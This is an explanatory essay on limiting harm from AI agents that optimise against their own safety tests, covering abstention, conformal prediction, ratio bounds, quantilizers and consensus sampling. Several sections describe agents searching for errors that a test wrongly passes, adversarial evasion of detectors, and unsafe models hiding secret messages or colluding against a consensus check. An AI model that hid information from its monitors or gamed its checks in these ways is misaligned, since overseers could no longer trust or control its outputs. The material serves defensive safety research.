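Calibrating on harmful cases takes few examples, but when such cases are rare, finding them can take so much testing that the method no longer reduces the work. Suppose one burrito in 10,000 is poisonous. If the agent accepts at most 1% of the poisonous ones, the chance that it makes a poisonous burrito in any given case is at most one in a million. Calibrating to that 1% error rate takes only 99 poisonous burritos, but finding them means testing about 990,000 burritos.

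The alternative is to produce the harmful cases on purpose. This worked for the robot because spilling rice does little harm and staged spills resemble real ones. Staged poisonings may not resemble real ones, for the same reason that adding burritos laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples doesn't prepare an agent for ricin. Choosing a smaller α is therefore practical where failures can be produced with little harm and look alike, but not where each one is deadly and may be of a new kind. If an agent designs its own burritos, even a million natural ones would be the wrong calibration set, because the agent's choices break exchangeability.

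## What happens when the agent searches for cases that pass the test

Once the agent chooses its own cases, the harm depends on how hard it searches. Suppose a test wrongly accepts one natural burrito recipe in 1,000, and the agent looks through N independent natural recipes before it picks one to make. The chance that it meets at least one bad recipe that passes is 1 − 0.999^N:

| Recipes searched | Chance of meeting a bad one that passes |
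|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If the agent's objective ranks such recipes above all others, the agent will make one whenever it finds one. Searching 1,000 candidates therefore raises its error rate from 0.1% to about 63%, although neither the test nor the supply of recipes has changed.

The error rate depends on the agent's objective as much as on the number of candidates. If the owner wants the cheapest burrito, and the bad recipes that pass contain a cheap but harmful filler, the 63% figure applies. If price is unrelated to the test's mistakes, the error rate stays at about 0.1%. A high error rate is likely when the agent maximises the same learned score that the test uses, because a recipe that the model overrates gets a high score, as the false successes did in Singh's robot experiments.

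A stricter test helps, but it has to be much stricter. If the agent searches 1,000 recipes and favours the bad ones, keeping the error rate at 0.1% requires a test that wrongly accepts only about one natural recipe in a million. Being 95% confident of that takes about 3 million natural test cases without a failure. A capable agent can also start with a natural recipe and keep changing it to raise the score, until it reaches something that no cook would have made. We can't infer from the test's error rate on natural recipes how likely it is to wrongly accept a recipe like that.

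### Which guarantees survive

A guarantee survives the search if its proof never uses where the case came from:

| Guarantee | Does it hold for cases the agent chose? |
|---|---|
| Every surviving hypothesis agrees, or the case is inside the tightest fit | Yes, for each case, if the true concept is in the class and the labels are right |
| Rough-set lower approximation | Yes, if the concept never varies within a granule |
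| Chow's rule | Only if the probabilities are right for the chosen cases |
| Error rate measured on a test set | No |
| Conformal prediction | No, unless someone corrects for the agent's choices |

Agreement among hypotheses remains reliable when the agent searches for cases that pass the test, because its soundness proof covers each case separately. Guarantees that hold only on average fail, because the agent can concentrate on the few cases where the test is wrong.

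However, the search also finds places where the whole hypothesis class is wrong. The agent that considered only single intervals of safe storage temperatures, for example, became certain that food keeps at 35 °C. Cooks store food either cold or hot, so tests in their kitchens would never reveal this mistake. But an agent that has to save electricity will choose the cupboard at 35 °C, because the fridge and the hot plate both use power. A realisability assumption that is nearly true is therefore much less reassuring for an agent that searches than for one that takes cases as they come.

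### Errors that search has found

Researchers have known since about 2013 that slightly altered images, called *adversarial examples*, can fool image classifiers. Adding a detector for suspicious inputs has not been a dependable remedy. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues report in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past all ten proposed detection methods they studied in 2017. Obvious alterations can work too, and spammers have evaded filters for explicit images with distortions such as a large coloured rectangle.

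Goldwasser and colleagues also tested SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain. They trained it on handwritten examples of eight lower-case letters and tried it on three test sets:

| Test set | Error rate | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 0.02% | 21% |
| Half ordinary, half upper-case | 0.81% | 46% |
| Half ordinary, half chosen by an adversary | 76.78% | 24% |

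The upper-case letters were unfamiliar, but nobody had chosen them for being misclassified, and the network mostly abstained on them. For the third set, an adversary looked for letters that a classifier got wrong and submitted thousands of near-identical copies. The network abstained on these barely more often than on ordinary letters. The paper doesn't specify what the 76.78% is a percentage of, but it states that SelectiveNet erred on all the adversary's letters.

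Ordinary optimisation can have a similar effect without an adversary. Luo's robots opened the wrong drawer more often after training on a learned score that could barely tell such failures from successes. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to propose sequences in a simulated version of protein design, where some sequences are infeasible. The model started from feasible solutions and learned from feedback on its own proposals. With no limit on how far the model could move from its starting behaviour, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. The proposals did not have to pass a test, so the result shows how far optimisation can move an agent from its starting distribution, but not how often the agent would fool a test.

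Research on abstention has been slow to deal with such changes. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still called covariate shift a "critical yet underexplored challenge" for classifiers that can abstain.

### Judging a whole batch at once

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a learner can cope with test cases chosen by an all-knowing adversary if it can abstain and can see all the unlabeled test cases before deciding which to reject. An adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it, but seeing the whole batch lets the learner notice a thousand copies of a case that might look normal by itself.

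Their method, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on n labelled natural examples.
2. Let the adversary choose n test cases, knowing h, the training data and the program.
3. Look for a hypothesis in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test cases. If there is one, reject every case on which the two disagree.
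4. Repeat with the remaining test cases until no such hypothesis exists.

Suppose the owner liked every burrito with 3 to 7 grams of chilli and disliked those with 9 or more, and h accepts anything from 3 to 8 grams. The agent submits plans for 1,000 burritos, of which 600 contain 7.9 grams. The hypothesis "3 to 7 grams" fits all the tastings but excludes those 600, which h accepts, so Rejectron rejects everything between 7 and 8 grams.

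The proof that few mistakes remain is short. If h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the test cases still accepted, the true concept itself would be a hypothesis of the kind described in step 3, so the method would not have stopped. The method also rejects few natural cases. It never rejects a training example, and fresh natural cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the batch and the share of natural cases rejected are both at most

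√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension of the class. For intervals, d is 2, so 100,000 labelled examples and as many test cases give a limit of about 2.7%. A limit of 0.1% takes about 110 million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no method can do much better.

This improves on strict agreement for classes such as rectangles, where a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain on a large share of natural cases. But the guarantee is again an average, now over the batch. If only one of the 1,000 planned burritos had 7.9 grams of chilli and ε were 1%, Rejectron would let it through. The guarantee therefore gives little protection when an agent makes one burrito at a time, or when one bad burrito is enough to do serious harm.

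The method also isn't guaranteed to accept much of what the agent designs. The share of the batch that it rejects is at most the share of natural cases it rejects plus the share of the batch that the adversary altered. If the agent designed every case, this limit is at least 100%.

The problem is worse when no concept in the hypothesis class is exactly right. Suppose the best concept in the class errs on up to a fraction η of both the natural and the test cases. Then no learner can guarantee that its error rate on the test cases and its rejection rate on natural cases are both below √(η/8). If η is 0.1%, this lower bound is 1.1%. If η is one in a million, the bound is about 0.035%, or 350 times η. Because of the square root, making the class a hundred times more accurate lowers the bound only tenfold.

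In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) ask how much computation this kind of guarantee takes. They consider natural examples from one distribution, P, and test cases from any other distribution, Q, where the same true concept determines the correct labels in both. The learner must make few errors on Q and reject few cases from P. To do this, it provably needs both the option to abstain and unlabelled cases from Q.

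Their method first splits the cases by the label a trained classifier gives them. Within each part, it trains further classifiers to pick out cases that clearly come from Q while picking out almost none from P, and it rejects the cases they pick out. Kalai and Kanade proved that the whole task is as hard as reliable learning, in which a learner must avoid one kind of error even when no concept fits the data perfectly. Reliable learning is probably easier than learning with arbitrary label errors, but it is still hard for some simple classes. For example, an efficient method for lists of required ingredients would also solve what they describe as a longstanding open problem in learning theory.

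Later work has made the approach more practical. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient methods for several basic classes, including half-planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that imitates an expert and can stop when its surroundings respond differently from before.

### Judging cases one at a time

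An agent often has to decide about each case as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that faces T cases in a row. Some come from the natural distribution and an adversary injects the others, but the learner doesn't know which are which. For each case, the learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. Its total error is the number of wrong answers on all cases plus the number of abstentions on natural ones, so abstaining on an injected case adds no error.

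The sauce that keeps up to some unknown temperature shows how this can work when the learner knows the natural distribution. At any point, the surviving hypotheses disagree about some range of temperatures:

1. While a natural case has more than a 1/T chance of falling in that range, the learner answers. It picks the label that, if correct, would leave more of the range unsettled. If it is wrong, the correct label settles at least half of the range, measured by natural probability.
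2. Once the chance is 1/T or less, the learner abstains on everything in the range.

In a million rounds, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, because halving a probability 20 times brings it below one in a million. On average, it abstains on at most one natural case. Both limits hold however many cases the adversary injects, whereas a learner that always had to answer could keep making mistakes forever. For a general class, Goel and colleagues proved that the total error grows at most in proportion to d² log T.

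Twenty mistakes are still far too many if each is a poisoning. For the sauce, the strict agreement rule is safer because it makes no mistakes. On average, it abstains on at most about 28 natural cases in a million rounds, because injected cases with correct labels can only narrow the range of disagreement. The method of Goel and colleagues is more useful for classes such as rectangles, where strict agreement abstains too often.

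Knowing the natural distribution is very valuable. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that without this knowledge the total error over T rounds can be at least proportional to √T, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. In their example, the concept is a hidden path through a tree, and the positive cases are those on the path. With a million rounds, the adversary can use 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In each block, the learner sees random branches from the next point on the path, and only one of about 1,000 branches is correct. One block, picked at random, is the natural one.

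A learner that always abstains is penalized only for the natural block, which is 1,000 rounds. A learner that always answers "no" makes about one mistake every 1,000 rounds until it sees the correct branch, which adds up to hundreds of mistakes over all the blocks. Mixing the two strategies doesn't help much, and the learner can't use what it finds out in one block to choose the branch in the next.

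*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) largely settled how good such a learner can be. When the natural distribution is known, the paper's learner makes at most about 192 mistakes on two-feature rectangles in a million rounds, and on average abstains on at most two natural cases. When the distribution is unknown and the injections are fixed in advance, the number of mistakes times the number of needless abstentions must be roughly dT for the hardest classes, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, if d is 1 and T is a million, a learner that makes about 1,000 mistakes may abstain needlessly about 1,000 times, and one that makes only about 10 may do so about 100,000 times.

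They also examined what happens when the learner doesn't see the correct label after abstaining. An agent that refuses to make a burrito is normally in this position, since it never finds out whether the burrito would have been good. It can't simply learn from the burritos it did make, because its own decisions selected them, which breaks exchangeability. Instead, their learner remembers every case without its label and uses labels only when it has made a mistake, which gives nearly the same guarantee.

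All these results assume that the labels are correct and come from a concept in the class. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) allows randomly flipped labels, but only for thresholds and only when the natural distribution is known.

This research also counts errors in a way that suits an agent under attack better than one that designs its own cases, because refusing an injected case carries no penalty. That makes sense when outsiders inject strange cases, since the owner wants the agent to refuse them. But if the agent designs every burrito, every case counts as injected, and it can refuse them all without penalty. The theorems therefore limit the agent's mistakes but don't guarantee that it will make any burritos.

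### Correcting for the agent's own choices

Unlike a learner facing an adversary, an agent that searches can know how its cases are chosen. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) used this knowledge to repair conformal prediction. In their example, an engineer measures how brightly some proteins glow, trains a model on the results and uses it to design a brighter protein. They call the resulting change in the data *feedback covariate shift*. The distribution of new designs depends on the training data, but the relationship between a design and its label stays the same.

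The repair gives each case x a weight,

w(x) = (probability that the agent designs x) / (natural probability of x).

Suppose 1% of the burritos people make are extra hot, but half of the agent's are. An extra-hot burrito then has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and any other has a weight of about 0.5. At a 5% error rate, the cut-off is the lowest score with at least 95% of the total weight at or below it, where the new burrito's weight is placed at infinity. If the calibration set has 99 burritos, one of them extra hot, its total weight is about 99.5. A new extra-hot burrito adds 50, which is about a third of the new total. Since more than 5% of the weight is now at infinity, the cut-off is infinite, so the prediction set contains every label and the agent abstains.

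The agent can act only if the calibration burritos have a total weight of at least 19 × 50 = 950, which takes about 950 burritos instead of the usual 19. If the agent makes a recipe a million times as often as people do, it needs about 19 million. The correction therefore makes the agent more cautious about the recipes it favours most.

This calculation treats the agent's way of choosing as fixed. If the agent learned it from the same examples that it uses for calibration, the weights have to account for that. This means working out, for each calibration case, what the agent would likely have designed if that case had been the new one and the new case had been in the training data. Fannjiang and colleagues proved that the prediction set then misses the true label with probability at most α, even if the model is poor. Calibrating on separate data avoids this extra work.

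The method was tested on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein with known brightness. With an error rate of 10%, the sets contained the true value about 90% of the time, as promised, and never more than 92.4% of the time. But when the search strongly favoured brightness and the model had few training examples, many sets contained the whole range of possible values. In a second experiment, with proteins from the shell of a virus, more than 17% of the sets were infinite at the strongest setting of the search. The guarantee still held, but the sets gave less information about the favoured designs as the search grew stronger.

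To apply the theorem, the agent must know the natural probabilities as well as its own policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Protein engineers often know the natural probabilities because they generated the training sequences themselves, but nobody knows how often people would make a particular burrito. The agent must also never design anything whose natural probability is zero, because weighting can't make up for cases that never occur in the calibration data.

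The assumption that labels stay the same is even more fragile. Suppose the record of each burrito lists its weight, chilli and colour. Among burritos made by people, 99.9% of those with a certain record are safe, because cooks use ordinary ingredients. The agent matches that record exactly but uses a toxic additive that nobody measures. The weights correct for how often each record occurs, but not for a change in the chance that a burrito with that record is safe. Knowing its own policy would help the agent only if it also recorded the additive, and then no burrito made by people would match the record.

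Agents that design things over many rounds change the data in each round. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to this situation. In principle, its method works for any sequence of cases whose joint probability density is known, by comparing how likely the data would have been in each possible order. Comparing every order is impractical because just 20 cases have more than two billion billion of them, so the paper also derives practical versions for agents that choose their own data.

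Even this doesn't let the agent choose its policy by looking at the guarantees. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, each of which causes harm 10% of the time, and someone tests each on its own 50 cases. Any one policy has only about a 0.5% chance of causing no harm in its test, but the chance that at least one policy causes none is 99.4%. An agent that picks the policy with the best record is again searching for errors in the test, now among policies instead of burritos.

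*Conformal Policy Control* addresses this by including the choice of policy in the calibration. The method starts from a policy that is already safe enough and considers steadily larger departures from it. It stops before the first one whose estimated risk, with an allowance for the unseen next case, exceeds the chosen limit. Prinster and colleagues proved that the average harm then stays within that limit, plus a term that depends on how much a single calibration case can change the choice. They note that this guarantee is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy across many cases than for judging whether a particular action is safe.

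## Staying close to ordinary actions

Conformal policy control keeps an agent near a policy that is already safe enough. The underlying idea is that a designer can limit how far the agent's behaviour as a whole departs from ordinary behaviour, without sorting cases into certain and uncertain ones.

Let b be the *natural distribution*, the one that arises without the agent's optimisation, such as the distribution of burritos made by people. Let d be the distribution of outcomes when the agent acts. A *ratio bound* with factor β requires

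d(x) ≤ β b(x) for every outcome x.

If c(x) is the harm that x does, and is never negative, the agent's expected harm is

Σ d(x)c(x) ≤ Σ β b(x)c(x) = β Σ b(x)c(x),

which is β times the natural expected harm. It is often convenient to give β in bits, meaning its logarithm to base 2. At 3 bits, β is 8. If one natural burrito in a million is poisonous, then at most eight in a million of the agent's burritos are.

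The proof holds whatever the agent wants. Even an agent that was trying to poison people could do so at most eight times in a million. In the earlier example, an agent that searched 1,000 recipes for the ones its test wrongly passed raised its error rate from 0.1% to 63%, about 630 times the natural rate. A cap of 8 times the natural rate would have kept it to 0.8%.

One way to satisfy the cap is to draw eight natural burritos and let the agent pick one. The chance that a particular burrito is among the eight is at most eight times the chance of getting it in a single draw, so the ratio can't exceed 8 however the agent picks. A three-bit cap therefore gives the agent roughly as much freedom as a choice among eight ordinary options.

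### Bits of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor, the first author of the 2016 research agenda, proposed the bound in 2015 in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. Taylor imagines a factory that prints burritos from files listing the position of every atom. The system learns the distribution b from files of human-made burritos. It uses a form of Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable pattern and would need unlimited computing power. Drawing a file from b and printing it should be about as safe as making another burrito in the usual way.

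Printing the single most probable file would not produce an ordinary burrito. A reply under the post explains that most of the information in a burrito describes the random thermal arrangement of its atoms, so the most probable burritos are small, cold and crystalline.

If the factory can't print every burrito, it could draw from b restricted to f, the set of printable burritos. This is dangerous because the only printable burritos might contain tiny machines that run a hostile AI. Solomonoff induction gives every possible file some probability, however small, and the restriction scales up the probabilities of the printable files until they add to 1, so the factory would be certain to print one of these dangerous burritos.

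Taylor measures this danger in *bits of unnaturalness*, defined as −log₂ of the probability that a natural burrito is in f. If one natural burrito in eight is printable, the restriction has 3 bits of unnaturalness and makes each printable burrito eight times as probable as before. If only one in 2^100 is printable, there are 100 bits and the bound is useless. For any other distribution d, the measure is the logarithm of the largest ratio d(x)/b(x).

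Limiting the largest ratio is stricter than limiting the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the agent's outcomes. A 3-bit limit on that average would let an agent poison 18% of its burritos, even if only one natural burrito in a million is poisonous. A commenter on the post suspected that a definition based on the maximum would be harder to exploit.

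A tight cap can also stop the system from using harmless new methods, because every new way of making burritos produces some that older methods rarely did. Suppose the factory folds every burrito with a perfectly straight seam, and one natural burrito in a million has one. The factory then needs a β of at least a million, or about 20 bits. With that β, a one-in-a-million natural risk of poison could become a certainty. Taylor had no clear way to tell which departures are safe.

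Adding examples can make the measure worse. If the designer doubles the training set with breakfast burritos that the factory can't print, the share of examples it can print halves, and its output counts as one bit less natural, although the designer only meant to allow more variety. Taylor wasn't sure this was a real problem, since the penalty grows little unless there are a great many new examples, and the designer could raise the cap as the set grows.

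Repeated draws are a more serious difficulty. Suppose one natural burrito in eight contains a trace of a metal that is harmless unless somebody eats ten such burritos in a row. At 3 bits, the agent may put the trace in every burrito. Ten in a row would happen naturally once in about a billion (2^30) tries, but the agent can make it certain without breaking the cap on any single burrito. If each burrito does its harm separately, the expected total stays within eight times the natural one, but harm that depends on the combination of all ten can become 2^30 times as likely. Taylor's example was a dangerous message contained in d, which people could largely reconstruct from enough burritos.

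The suggested remedy is to cap the process that produces d. In a kitchen, the agent might choose a cook rather than burritos, and serve whatever that cook makes. No cook may be more than eight times as likely to be chosen as under a random choice, so a sequence of burritos of any length is at most eight times as probable as it would be from a randomly chosen cook. If one cook in 1,000 puts the metal in everything, the agent picks such a cook at most 0.8% of the time.

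### The radioactive burrito

*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Stuart Armstrong, 2017) describes how the measure can favour the wrong burritos. A distant gamma-ray burst raises the level of carbon-14 in the world's food, and every training burrito comes from that period, so the system learns that burritos are slightly radioactive. By the time it has to make its own, the excess carbon-14 has faded, so no ordinary burrito it can make matches b, and the unnaturalness of its options is infinite.

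The designers respond by giving the system more options. The training burritos came wrapped in tin foil, and bits of it sometimes got into the food, so b allows for varying amounts of metal. The system can now fill a burrito with tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon-12 to restore the expected share of carbon-14. Such burritos are possible under b, so allowing machines in the food has lowered the measured unnaturalness.

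Taylor asked whether these burritos would be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no nanomachines. Armstrong agreed, but said that b still allowed them and that it ruled out every normal burrito because all the examples were equally radioactive. He added that perhaps he should have chosen a better example.

Taylor's question raises a reasonable concern. A burrito full of machines might have 200 bits of unnaturalness, which is less than infinity but far above a 3-bit cap, so the agent would make neither kind of burrito. The concern is more serious if a designer keeps raising the cap until the agent does something, because the agent will print the machines first. Ordinary methods may be unable to reproduce a bias that the examples share, while a very capable agent can.

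### Quantilizers and lost benefits

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a blog post announcing a paper by Taylor, describes a *quantilizer*, an agent that ranks the actions a person might take by their expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%, for example. Each of those actions becomes ten times as probable, so the expected harm is at most ten times the natural harm. No other agent under the same ratio bound can expect more utility, because a quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the bound allows. Quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of natural distribution and can do badly in repeated games. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested them on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. They did better on the true goal than agents that maximised the score, but only one, which imitated the top 1% of demonstrations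 of a hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

A commenter on Taylor's original post questioned the value of a bound on harm, because an agent can do no harm and still leave people much worse off than ordinary behaviour would have if it stops producing rare, very good outcomes. People might then regret using the agent, and the ratio bound doesn't limit that regret. Suppose one natural burrito in 1,000 leads a cook to invent a dish worth 10,000. Inventions alone then make natural cooking worth 10 per burrito on average. An agent that never makes such a burrito loses all of that, and the loss has no limit if inventions can be worth any amount.

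Carey made the point precise by splitting an action's value into a part that the agent's score captures and a hidden part. The quantilizer's guarantee holds if the hidden part has an upper limit. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, no strategy has any guarantee except imitating the demonstrations exactly. For example, among 100 equally common actions, suppose one has a hidden benefit of M, one has a hidden harm of M, and the rest have neither. The average hidden value under imitation is zero. If the top ten actions by score include the harmful one but not the beneficial one, the average under a 0.1-quantilizer is −M/10, and M has no limit.

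Taylor noticed a version of this problem. Any burrito might change history, for better or worse, and in ordinary cooking the two possibilities roughly cancel. One bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove the half with good effects. Carey's forum post *when to use quantilization* therefore lists, among the conditions for relying on a quantilizer, that it must not make enormous unseen benefits rarer. This condition seems reasonable for making a burrito, but it is much harder to defend for an agent that does open-ended research, where a few rare successes may account for most of the value.

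### Agreement among several models

A ratio bound protects only to the extent that its natural distribution is safe, and for text, code or images there may be no distribution known to be safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts instead from several models, of which some unknown subset is safe. It targets harms that no inspection of the output can find, such as a flaw planted in a long program or a secret message hidden in a picture. A model that hides something in its output gives that output a much higher probability than the other models do, and the method uses this difference.

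Given k models, a number s of them assumed to be safe, and a limit R, the method works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to y. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all k.
3. After a rejection, try again, up to R times in all. If nothing passes, abstain.

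Suppose three models propose recipes and s is 2. If they give a bean burrito probabilities of 8%, 9% and 10%, the method accepts it with probability 8.5/9, or 94%. If an unsafe model gives a poisonous recipe a probability of 90% and the other two give it one in a million, the method accepts it about once in every 300,000 times it comes up.

In any round, the chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. This average cancels with the denominator of the acceptance probability, so the chance of drawing and accepting y is the average of the s smallest probabilities. That is no more than the average over the safe models, whichever those are. Over R rounds, the chance of producing any kind of harmful output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This is a ratio bound with β = R, and it applies without a definition of "harmful". If R is 8 and the safe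 models are each harmful once in a million outputs, the combination is harmful at most eight times in a million, whatever the third model does.

Kalai and colleagues also show that the unsafe models have little control over the output. The procedure gives the same results as one in which the safe models write R drafts and the unsafe models influence only which draft, if any, is released. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so each call can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information.

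With R rounds, the method abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round yields an output. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. Suppose two safe models each choose equally among five burritos and share only one option, so their overlap is 0.2. If the unsafe model gives the shared burrito no probability, that burrito's three probabilities are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, and the two smallest average 0.1. In the worst case for this overlap, Z is therefore 0.1, and the method abstains with probability 0.9^R. Getting this below 10% takes 22 rounds, and getting it below 1% takes 44. The permitted risk rises to 22 or 44 times that of the safe models, respectively.

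*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often, and that unsafe models can collude by giving safe outputs very low probabilities. Its alternative never abstains, and instead picks one of the rejected outputs after R rejections. This adds a term to the bound, equal to (1 − Z)^R times the chance that this last pick is unsafe. If Z is 0.001 and R is 8, the first factor is 99%, so the bound offers almost no protection when the models barely overlap. Kalai and colleagues had already proved that any method that always gives an output must allow a ratio of at least 1/Z (here 1,000) relative to some possible safe set, so a method must sometimes abstain to keep a low cap when the models disagree.

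Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments. In the first, two safe sources produced strings of 64 bits that were random or nearly random, while an unsafe source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. The method suppressed long messages much better than short ones. A random string contains a given one-bit message by chance half the time, but a given 16-bit message only once in 65,536 times.

In the second experiment, an image model drew pictures for 30 prompts, such as a lighthouse in a storm. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did:

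| R | Abstention, by the formula | Abstention, observed | Pictures with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0% | 0 of 30 |

The paper calls the test a sanity check. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source put all its probability on a single picture, which made it easy to detect.

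Separately trained language models may overlap very little, especially in long answers, where small differences in habits such as punctuation can accumulate. Overlap is much easier to get for yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering the models towards a shared distribution, for example by having large models give short hints to a small one that is unlikely to hide anything. Leaks can also add up over repeated calls. With R at 8, each call can leak up to 3.17 bits, so the bound does not rule out leaking the whole 67-bit card number over 22 calls. Agreement among the models does not protect against a weakness they all share, and language models often share a weakness to prompts designed to defeat their safety training.

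### Setting the cap from data

The designer has to pick β in Taylor's bound, and it's not obvious whether 3 bits or 10 would be reasonable for a given kitchen. Prinster and colleagues choose it from records of what happened under a safe policy. Their method limits each action's probability to β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose a cook makes plain burritos 90% of the time, hot ones 9% and wild-mushroom ones 1%, and these make people ill in 0.1%, 2% and 20% of cases respectively. An agent trained to please adventurous customers would make them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Clipping at β = 2 caps each of the agent's figures at twice the cook's, which leaves 10%, 18% and 2%. These rescale to 33%, 60% and 7%.

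The agent doesn't know the rates of illness, so it estimates them from the cook's records and weights each record by how much more often the clipped policy would take that action. It then adds an allowance for the next burrito, which it treats as harmful and gives the largest weight that any burrito could have. With 1,000 records that happen to match the true rates, the results are:

| β | Plain | Hot | Mushroom | Estimated harm | With the allowance |
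|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 11% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 9 | 20% | 61% | 18% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| 60 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 12.6% | 17.6% |

If the owner accepts a 5% risk, the agent raises β from the safe end and stops at about 5. Because of rescaling, the final ratio differs from β. At β = 5, the agent makes mushroom burritos 11 times as often as the cook does.

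Only two of the three main experiments tested the cap itself. The other used a related method to filter false claims out of a language model's medical answers. Over 25 random splits of the data, that method held the share of false claims at or below each chosen level and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to study from data on robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use, but some were off limits. With the risk limit at 20%, the cap kept violations to that level while the learner's predictions improved, in some cases becoming more accurate than those of a learner with no limit.

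In the third experiment, the simulated protein design, more than 80% of an unrestricted model's proposals were infeasible. The cap kept that share near the level the user chose. Limits above 60% even led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A 60% failure rate is tolerable when a failure uses up one simulated test, but we can learn little from these results about harms that must be very rare. If the limit is one in a million and the largest weight is 8, the allowance alone requires about 8 million records.

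The method needs a starting policy whose true risk is already within the limit, and the environment must stay the same. If the kitchen's supplier changes and wild mushrooms become more dangerous, the cook's old records understate the risk, and someone has to calibrate again. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These take too long to compute over many rounds of redesign, so the experiments used approximations.

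### Compared with a certain region

Inside a certain region, an agent may repeat any accepted action without limit, so one wrongly accepted action can be enough for disaster. The agent that considered only single intervals of safe storage temperatures could keep all its chicken at 35 °C to save electricity. If one cook in 1,000 does this, an agent capped at eight times the human rate does it at most eight times in 1,000, even though it is just as wrong about the temperature. The cap still works when the agent optimises, because it limits how much the agent can optimise, and it doesn't require the true concept to be in any hypothesis class.

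However, the agent can still cause any harm that occurs in the natural distribution. If one natural burrito in 100 causes food poisoning, a ratio cap of 8 allows up to eight in 100. A sound certain region would allow none, because its guarantee covers each accepted burrito, whereas the ratio cap limits only the average rate. Small risks also add up over many uses. At eight poisonings per million burritos, an agent that makes 100,000 burritos can expect to cause up to 0.8 poisonings.

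The natural distribution has to be accurate about rare dangers, which is difficult when the agent learns it from examples. After 3,000 harmless burritos, a poisoning rate of one in 1,000 is still just about plausible. If the learned distribution includes poison at that rate, a 3-bit cap allows eight poisonings in 1,000, even if people almost never poison anyone. The distribution must also describe everything that affects the harm, because the cap can't limit a toxin that the distribution leaves out. This is easier when the agent uses the same ingredients and tools as the cooks, because the same actions then have much the same effects.

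The cap also limits what a capable agent can achieve. If people succeed at a task once in eight tries, 3 bits are enough for an agent to succeed every time. If people succeed once in a million tries, the agent needs about 20 bits, and a cap that high also allows a one-in-a-million natural disaster to happen every time.

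## What the agent does in boundary cases

An agent that abstains still does something, even if it only stands still, so the rule "act only on the sure cases" works only if abstaining is safe. For a laboratory robot, it often is. If the robot can't tell whether a flask contains water or acid, it can leave the flask on the bench, where it won't become more dangerous. A self-driving car at motorway speed has no safe way to abstain when it can't tell whether the shape ahead is a plastic bag or a child. If the car brakes hard, the lorry behind may hit it, and if it carries on, it may hit a child.

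A *safe default action* is one the agent can always take and that does tolerable harm however the doubtful question turns out. Whether an agent has one often depends on what it did earlier. A car that slowed down when the fog set in can still stop gently. A surgical robot can safely decline an operation before the first incision but not halfway through. An agent that relies on abstaining therefore has to plan ahead to avoid situations where doing nothing could be disastrous.

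Under Chow's rule, the agent needs less certainty to act when abstaining is more harmful. In the kitchen, where asking had a loss of 5, the agent had to be 95% sure before it acted. If abstaining has a loss of 60, as stopping in fast traffic might, and a wrong act has a loss of 100, the threshold falls to 40%. Above that threshold, abstaining would do more expected harm than acting.

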